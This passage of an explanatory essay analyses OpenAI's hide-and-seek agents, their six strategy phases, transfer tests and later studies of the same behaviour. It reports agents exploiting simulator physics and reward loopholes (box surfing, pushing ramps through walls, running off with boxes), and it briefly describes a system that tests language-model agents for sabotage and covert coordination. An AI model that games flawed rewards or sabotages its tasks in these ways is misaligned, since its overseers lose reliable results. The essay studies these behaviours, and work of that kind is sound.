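These invented numbers illustrate how the single curve averages the seekers' progress at surfing with the hiders' progress at preventing it, and teams that have time to use the defence with teams that don't. In this example, separate reward curves for each team size would show the defence working, with the reward rising for teams of three and falling for the others.

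The researchers therefore had to rely on the recordings and the locking statistic to recognise the sixth phase. They counted it as a phase because the hiders had adopted a new strategy, even though it didn't restore their advantage over the seekers.

### Tricks outside the six phases

The agents did other things that nobody had planned. The researchers list several cases, including box surfing, in which agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment.

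In early versions with no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders also learned, in rare cases, to take a box and run away with it endlessly, as Packt Hub reported from OpenAI's post. The box shielded them from view as they ran, so the strategy earned the reward, but it did not resemble the game the researchers had in mind. The penalty for straying too far makes running away a poor strategy.

Hiders also found a way to get rid of ramps altogether by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles, according to Benson. Physics simulations typically calculate contact between solid objects approximately and in small time steps, so an object that hits a wall hard enough at an awkward angle can end up on the other side. Removing a ramp is a more thorough defence than locking it, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp.

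Seekers exploited the simulation too. They could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Tech Monitor. OpenAI wrote in its Twitter announcement, which The Sociable reproduced, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

Engadget said the agents "eventually" learned the ramp trick after the other strategies, which makes it sound like a further phase. OpenAI described these exploits as lessons it had learned on the way to its result. The running trick certainly comes from a version of the environment without the penalty. It's therefore safer to treat the exploits as events from various points in the environment's development than as later steps in the same sequence.

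The researchers also tried games with different aims, including one in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders trapped the seekers in a corner, though someone who had watched them build forts would probably have expected a fort around the food. Trapping the seekers kept the food just as safe and earned the same reward. In the original game, too, "fort building" describes the solution the hiders happened to find, since they were rewarded only for staying out of the seekers' sight.

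### Explaining a trick and foreseeing it

Once the researchers had seen a seeker ride a box, they could explain it completely using rules they had written themselves. Under those rules, agents apply a force to their own bodies, gripping a box joins the agent to it, and agents can still climb a locked ramp. Observers never explained OpenAI Five's early buybacks against OG as completely, although they also knew the rules of Dota 2.

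Yet the researchers hadn't predicted box surfing from those rules. Each rule looks minor on its own. For example, letting agents push themselves in mid-air hardly matters while they spend nearly all their time on the ground. To foresee surfing, someone would have had to combine this rule with the rules for gripping and locking, and with the hiders' habit of leaving ramps at the edge of the play area. The hiders weren't given this habit by the rules but learned it after about 110 million episodes, and they did something else in the simpler game.

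Ramps passing through walls would have been even harder to predict than agents riding boxes. Someone reading the rules carefully could in principle have worked out that a gripped box moves with its rider, but the rules imply that a ramp can't pass through a wall. The exploit depends on errors in how the simulation calculates contact, and the practical way to find those errors is to run the simulation with something that tries many angles.

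Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he was sceptical about the project's usefulness, and asked whether the result should surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft. His question was reasonable, since self-play had already produced unfamiliar strategies in both games. But a researcher who expects a surprise without being able to name it still doesn't know which rule to change or which statistic to track. The box movement curve was useful because someone could connect its slight rise to seekers riding boxes, which no one could have done before seekers had started riding them.

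After box surfing emerged, the researchers wrote that the range of strategies in this environment is limited and that the agents would probably not get past the six they had described. They knew the environment much better by then, but they had earlier thought the limit was four, and the seekers had needed 270 million episodes to get past it. The published curves end at about 500 million episodes, only around 40 million after the point where Quanta placed surf defence.

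## Whether the six-phase account of hide-and-seek holds up

The researchers who named the six phases also designed the game, trained the agents and chose the recordings that illustrate each name. Their account would be more convincing if the same phases appeared when someone repeated the training or changed the game, if people could predict from the names what the agents could do in other settings, and if a method that didn't use the names divided the games in the same way. The researchers tried some of these checks and released their code and several trained agents, which let others try more.

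### Repeating the training

The published curves for the six phases come from three training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Three runs are too few to show that the sequence is typical, because even if only half of all such runs followed it, all three would do so one time in eight. The sequence is unlikely to be a rare accident, though, because if only one run in ten followed it, all three would do so one time in a thousand.

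The game itself partly determines the order of the phases. Seekers gain little from a ramp until hiders shut themselves in, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers use them. So a run that reaches ramp defence has probably gone through the earlier phases in the same order.

It's harder to say when one phase ends and the next begins. The researchers' main description puts ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also reports that their standard model needed 132.3 million. Training runs may vary that much, or the researchers may have required the behaviour to be more common in one case than in the other.

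The sequence also depends on how the agents learned. Agents with their own parameters instead of one shared policy still reached all six phases, though they needed more episodes. But agents never reached ramp defence when the researchers used a quarter or less of the usual batch size, which is the amount of experience behind each small update.

The phases that appeared also depended on the value function. When the researchers limited it to what the agent itself could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing power. This may be because a hider that locks a ramp at the edge and turns away can no longer see the ramp, so a value function with the same limited view would need to rely on memory to give the hider credit for locking it. Ramp defence might still have appeared with more computing power.

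The researchers describe the strategies as "solely a result" of competition between the agents. That is a fair description of the reward, but competition alone didn't produce ramp defence at this scale. The agents also needed large batches and a value function with information that no player had.

### Changing the environment

The researchers tested how much the phases depended on variety in the training games by making the games more uniform and counting how many phases appeared.

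| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

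In the versions with movable shields, the hiders learned to run away while holding a box between themselves and the seeker. The researchers call this a less sophisticated strategy.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that variety helps new strategies appear. Its table supports a narrower conclusion, because nearly all the difference comes from the walls. Every version with walls reached six phases, and no version without them got past four. Fixing the number and shapes of the boxes made no difference with or without walls. Team size mattered only without walls.

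Removing the walls makes the games more uniform, but it also takes away building material. In the researchers' examples, hiders often make a shelter from two boxes and a wall. In an open space they have to surround themselves with boxes, which a lone hider may not have time to do. This would explain why teams of up to three still reached four phases without walls while single hiders used shields. Training agents with walls in the same place in every game would help separate the two effects. If all six phases still appeared, walls would matter mainly because hiders can build against them.

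The simpler version of the game, in which hiders pull the ramp into their shelter, comes close to this test. Its doors move but its inner walls don't, and its agents reached four phases. But its only ramp ends up inside the shelter, which rules out box surfing, so the missing phases may have nothing to do with a lack of variety.

The table doesn't give the number of runs or the length of training for each version. Box surfing appeared late in the main game, so "four phases" could mean either that the agents had run out of strategies or that the researchers had stopped too early.

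The agents also needed far more episodes to progress when the researchers changed the minimum number of long boxes, or gave each agent its own locks instead of locks that the whole team could open. The six phases are a good description of what happened in the main game, but a much weaker guide to what agents would do in another version of hide-and-seek.

### Five tests of skill

The researchers tested whether the agents' skills carried over to new tasks, much as a person who can build a shelter for themselves could probably build one around something else. They gave the agents five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek.

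In four of the tasks, the researchers reset the last layer of the trained network to random values and let the agent practise. They compared its progress with the progress of one agent that started from scratch and another that was curiosity-driven, meaning it had trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

For object counting, the researchers instead held the agent in place, left its network unchanged, and trained a small classifier to read the answer from its hidden state, much as the decoders did for OpenAI Five. For the agent without earlier training, the classifier read the hidden state of a random network.

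| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and tell how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-driven agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
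| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents that started from scratch, but slower to learn |

Coming first in three tests out of five is weak evidence of general skill. If the three kinds of agent were equally good, the hide-and-seek agents would still come first in at least three tests about 21% of the time by chance. The researchers ran each comparison with three random seeds, or six for the blueprint task because its results varied more. They describe the differences as "not drastic".

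The shelter result fits the phase names least well. Building a shelter resembles fort building more than any of the other tasks does, yet agents that had built forts over millions of games learned it more slowly than agents with no experience with boxes.

OpenAI explains that the agent has a "latent skill" for building but can't use it in other contexts without more training. The researchers suspect that the network stores its skills in entangled form, so further training can't easily separate handling boxes from the rest of the game. On this view, the agents did better on some tests because they could reuse what they had learned about recognising objects, which transfers more easily than a skill.

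The set-up may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. The tests had no preparation phase, so the researchers set the inputs describing it to zero. If those inputs are also zero when the preparation phase ends in the game, the agents received the signal they normally get when building is over and the hiders stay put. The researchers could check this by repeating the tests with the inputs from the start of a game. If the agents then built shelters quickly, the skill would be more general than the published result suggests.

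A further experiment suggests that the agents' skill generalizes a little. The researchers put the agents, without extra training, into games with up to six hiders instead of three, or with three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually as the numbers rose, so their habits didn't depend on the exact numbers they had trained with.

### What the tests do to "tool use" and "object permanence"

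The researchers also gave the five tests to agents from each of the six phases. If the phases mark growing skill with objects, agents from the later phases should do better at building.

Scores on the two construction tasks had little connection with the phases, and agents from the first phase, who had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps, did about as well as the others. Scores on the lock and return task rose from each phase to the next, and agents from the sixth phase did 20% better than those from the first. The agents' memory for places therefore seems to have improved steadily, while their general ability to arrange boxes did not.

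"Tool use" is still a reasonable name for what seekers do with ramps, since a ramp gives them a view they couldn't otherwise get. But when applied to people and animals, the phrase usually suggests an understanding that would help with other objects and problems, and the tests give little reason to think the agents have it.

The forts did change to suit their purpose in another version of the game, where hiders could earn extra reward by eating food. Eaten food reappeared elsewhere within a central square. When the sides of the square were a fifth or a sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The researchers trained separate agents for each size, so training fitted the fort to the reward, and the result doesn't show that the hiders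 weighed the effort of building a larger fort. Testing whether an agent can adjust a fort to its needs would require changing the size of the square after the agent has finished training.

"Object permanence" is a term from developmental psychology for understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The object counting test was meant to measure it. Agents from the first phase did extremely well, but later training removed the ability, and agents from every later phase did far worse, as did both comparison groups.

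Perhaps agents need to track things that pass behind walls when they spend their games running and chasing, but not when they sit in a closed fort. The researchers did not test this, but they found a similar pattern among the curiosity-driven agents, where the ones that handled boxes better were worse at counting them. They suggest that counting may depend on something unrelated to navigation or tool use.

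The test's name also implies more than the test can show. A network could pass by counting the boxes that went left, without representing any box once it was behind the wall. A stricter test would let the agent act. For example, researchers could hide a box the agent needs, move the agent, and see whether it takes the shortest route to where the box must now be.

### More hands or better teamwork

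The researchers say that hiders learn an efficient division of labour. Their main figures come from surf defence, where teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider and teams of three locked 36% more.

Extra hands alone could produce these figures. Suppose that each hider ignores its teammates and has the same chance, p, of locking any given box before time runs out. With n hiders, the share of boxes that at least one of them locks is

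1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single hider locks 75% of the boxes, the formula gives these results:

| Hiders | Share of boxes locked | Increase over one hider | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | – | – |
| 2 | 94% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 31% | 36% |

With p at 72%, the increases are 28% and 36%. Hiders who ignored one another could therefore come very close to the reported numbers, but this doesn't prove that they did ignore one another. All the hiders use the same policy, so without some coordination they might tend to choose the same boxes, and the team would then lock fewer than the formula predicts.

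Some recordings look more like teamwork. Hiders building a shelter often bring a box each. In the simpler game, one hider drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate, who has just brought in the ramp. In the game where hiders trapped the seekers in a corner, two do the pushing while the third follows at a distance, then fetches a box and closes the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

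The last example is hard to explain unless the agents are adjusting to what the others are doing. The passed box is less clear, since the first hider may just have let go of a box that happened to be near the second. The researchers chose these recordings as illustrations, so the recordings don't show how often such behavior occurs.

A better test of teamwork would use the same starting room several times. Two hiders would play together in some games and alone, from the same starting positions, in others. The researchers would then count the boxes that at least one of them locked when alone. If the team locked more boxes than that, the hiders would have to be dividing the work. The rooms would need enough boxes that two independent hiders couldn't lock nearly all of them. The researchers could then remove each hider's information about its teammate and see whether the two went for the same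 box more often.

### Sorting games without knowing the names

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested the phase names in *Beyond Rewards* with MOHBA, a method that sorts recorded games by how the agents behave. It uses only a record of each situation and the actions the agents took in it, so it needs no rewards, phase names or access to the agents' networks.

MOHBA summarises each game with one list of numbers, z, for the agents' joint behaviour and another, zᵢ, for each agent i. Each list has only four or eight numbers. Another network has to predict every action of agent i from the current situation, s, and zᵢ. If two agents act differently in similar situations, s isn't enough to predict their actions, so zᵢ has to carry information about each agent's style of play.

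Training adjusts the networks to make this total as large as possible:

Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) − β × (D₁ + D₂)

The first part is higher when the network gives high probability to the actions the agents took. D₁ measures how far the agents' lists depart from what one would expect given z, which keeps each agent's summary connected to the joint one. D₂ measures how far z departs from a pattern of several clusters, which tends to group similar games. β sets the weight of both penalties. After training, each game is a point on a map, and games with similar behaviour should lie close together.

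In a simple test, three agents earned reward for climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar rewards, although the agents had settled on different hills. This difference was visible in MOHBA's map but not in the reward curves. The map also showed which of the three agents behaved differently.

Omidshafiei and colleagues used four of the trained hide-and-seek agents that OpenAI had released, which OpenAI had labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 games with each, with two hiders and two seekers per game, then pooled the games and gave them to MOHBA without the labels. Afterwards they coloured each point on the map by its label. The games formed clusters that matched the four labels well, both for the group as a whole and for individual agents.

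The result is good evidence that the four sets of agents play differently, but weaker evidence that the labels describe the differences correctly. The sets came from widely separated stages of training, so the agents may also differ in how fast they move or how sharply they turn. MOHBA could separate them by such habits even if none of them had built a fort. One could check this by applying MOHBA to games recorded throughout training. If the phases are real divisions, the points should stay close together within a phase and jump when a new one begins. Four sets of agents from within a single phase should also be much harder to separate.

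On the map, fort building also appeared slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use did, although ramp use comes between them in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because seekers have trouble finding the hiders in both phases. The seekers' own maps show the same pattern, which fits that explanation.

The difference was small, and flattening such a map into a picture can distort distances. If the difference is real, the games may divide more by whether the seekers are currently shut out than by what the agents have learned. Surf defence should then lie near fort building and ramp defence, and box surfing near ramp use. Omidshafiei and colleagues didn't include the last two phases, so their study can't test this prediction or show whether a method without labels would have found the strategy that surprised OpenAI's researchers most.

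### Changing one thing at a time

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, a project from about the same time as OpenAI's, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider in a simpler game and then changed the conditions to see what caused its strategy. The hider saw images from its own viewpoint. The seeker followed a fixed rule. It moved towards the hider if the hider was in view, otherwise went to where it had last seen the hider, and then toured the room. The hider earned a tiny reward for each step it survived and a large penalty for being caught.

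Chen and colleagues trained a new hider from scratch under each set of conditions. The standard hider turned away from the seeker and ran. A slower hider spent more time out of sight, with an obstacle in view. A faster one tended to watch the seeker in the open and run only when the seeker came close. When the faster hider was also rewarded for staying unseen, it followed the seeker from behind. Because the changes in training conditions were known, comparing these hiders gives better evidence about what causes a strategy than watching one set of agents could.

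They also tested whether a simple classifier could predict from the hider's network whether the seeker could see the hider. They ran the same test on untrained networks for comparison.

| Hider | Games survived | Accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| Faster | 34% | 78% | 60% |
| Faster, with reward for staying unseen | 33% | 63% | 60% |
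| Facing an unpredictable seeker | 23% | 95% | 65% |
| With reward for staying unseen | 19% | 95% | 66% |
| Unpredictable seeker and changing rooms | 18% | 95% | 71% |
| Slower | 1% | 81% | 69% |

The hiders that survived most often did not have the networks with the clearest information about being seen. Chen and colleagues argue that a moderate handicap leads to the richest representations, because a strong hider can rely on quick reactions and a very weak one hardly learns at all. Accuracy varied even among untrained networks, so the task may have been easier in some conditions than in others. Still, the three largest gains in accuracy from training, of 24 to 30 points, were in hiders with middling survival rates. But the comparison covers only seven hiders, and an unpredictable seeker changes more than the difficulty of the game.

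The success of OpenAI's hiders at hiding is poor evidence of what their network represents. A hider in a closed fort may not need to register whether a seeker can see it, because the fort blocks the seeker's view either way. "Hiding" describes the result well, but someone would have to examine the network to find out whether it contains anything like the idea of being hidden.

### Language models as players and observers

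*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained foundation model. One hider and one seeker take turns to act, seeing only computer-generated images and moving by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviews what went wrong and adds notes to a file that its successor can read. The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (about 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp by the tenth (about 50 games).

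OpenAI's agents needed millions of episodes for the same steps, but the report rightly warns against comparing their efficiency directly, because the newer agents had already learned about ramps and shelters in earlier training. That training also makes them poor independent evidence for OpenAI's phases, since it may have included text about hide-and-seek strategies, possibly including those of OpenAI's own agents. The two strategies did appear in the same order, but in this game too a seeker has little use for a ramp until something blocks its way.

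Language models can also take over some of the observer's work. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* warned that watching the agents would become impractical as environments grew. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a language model to summarise training games. The model searches batches of summaries for shared strategies, repeated mistakes and new behaviour, and must support its main observations with quotations from the games. It then proposes 10 to 20 hypotheses about what the agents are doing.

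This might help researchers notice things they hadn't thought to measure, which at first included box surfing. However, those games are mostly text, while a hide-and-seek recording is a list of positions and forces. Someone would first have to turn the recording into words or video, and a description such as "the box moved 4 metres" might leave out that a seeker was standing on it.

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) starts from an already named behaviour, such as sabotage or covert coordination. Its system creates or adapts text games in which that behaviour could be useful, and compares them with matched control games that lack the added incentive. Language-model judges and coded checks then decide whether an agent attempted the behaviour, carried it out and succeeded. Human reviewers checked parts of the system.

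Hide-and-seek would be easier to analyse if researchers distinguished between attempting a strategy, carrying it out, and succeeding with it. A seeker attempts box surfing when it brings a loose box to a locked ramp, carries out the strategy when it rides the box, and succeeds when riding the box lets it see a hider. Counting attempts separately would also let researchers recognise surf defence while the hiders' reward was still falling.

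In Gu and colleagues' system, only a positive coded check overrides the judges. This avoids missing behaviour that is hard to express in code, but it also means that a negative check can't correct a judge that mistakes an accident for sabotage. Language models learned their vocabulary from people, so they may share the human habit of reading a purpose into an action. If such a model also reported "fort building" in hide-and-seek, its agreement with the researchers would be weaker evidence than MOHBA's clusters, which use no words.

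### Human words for the agents' behaviour

A sceptic could object that phrases such as "tool use", "division of labour" and "intentionally" make the agents sound too much like people. OpenAI's researchers can partly answer this with their comparison to curiosity-driven agents, in which they claim that hide-and-seek led to "far more human interpretable behaviors", such as building shelters.

The curiosity-driven agents received a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a state, where N is the number of times they had visited it, including the current visit. The reward dropped from 0.1 for the first visit to 0.01 for the hundredth. The agents moved the boxes a lot when the count used only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. With so many details to vary, an agent can probably find unfamiliar states without going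 near a box. Another curiosity method, designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better.

This supports the researchers' claim that competition can get agents to use objects without anyone choosing which features should count as interesting. But they measured how far boxes and agents moved, which doesn't show whether people can interpret the movement. The researchers watched the agents and judged for themselves that one group's behaviour made more sense.

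Viewers also know much more about the aims of the hiders and seekers than about those of the curiosity-driven agents. Nearly everyone has played hide-and-seek, so viewers can guess why a hider drags a box to a doorway. The curiosity-driven agents' aim depended on a record of past visits that viewers couldn't see. A box pushed into an empty corner may look pointless only because viewers don't know that it is the first box to go there.

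The objection is strongest when a word implies a thought or a general ability. The researchers had no evidence about what a hider represents when it drags a box, and the transfer tests count against a general ability to build. The objection is much weaker for "fort", because anyone can check whether locked boxes surround the hiders and whether seekers can see in. The phrase "a closed arrangement of locked boxes" would be longer but no more accurate.

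Researchers could test whether hide-and-seek agents are easier to interpret than curiosity-driven ones by recruiting people who had no part in the project. Each person would watch the first half of a game with one kind of agent and predict where the boxes would end up. Half of each group would be told what the agents were rewarded for, which for the curiosity-driven agents would include a map of earlier visits. If that map made the curiosity-driven agents as predictable as the hide-and-seek agents, the difference OpenAI noticed would come mostly from what viewers know about the reward.
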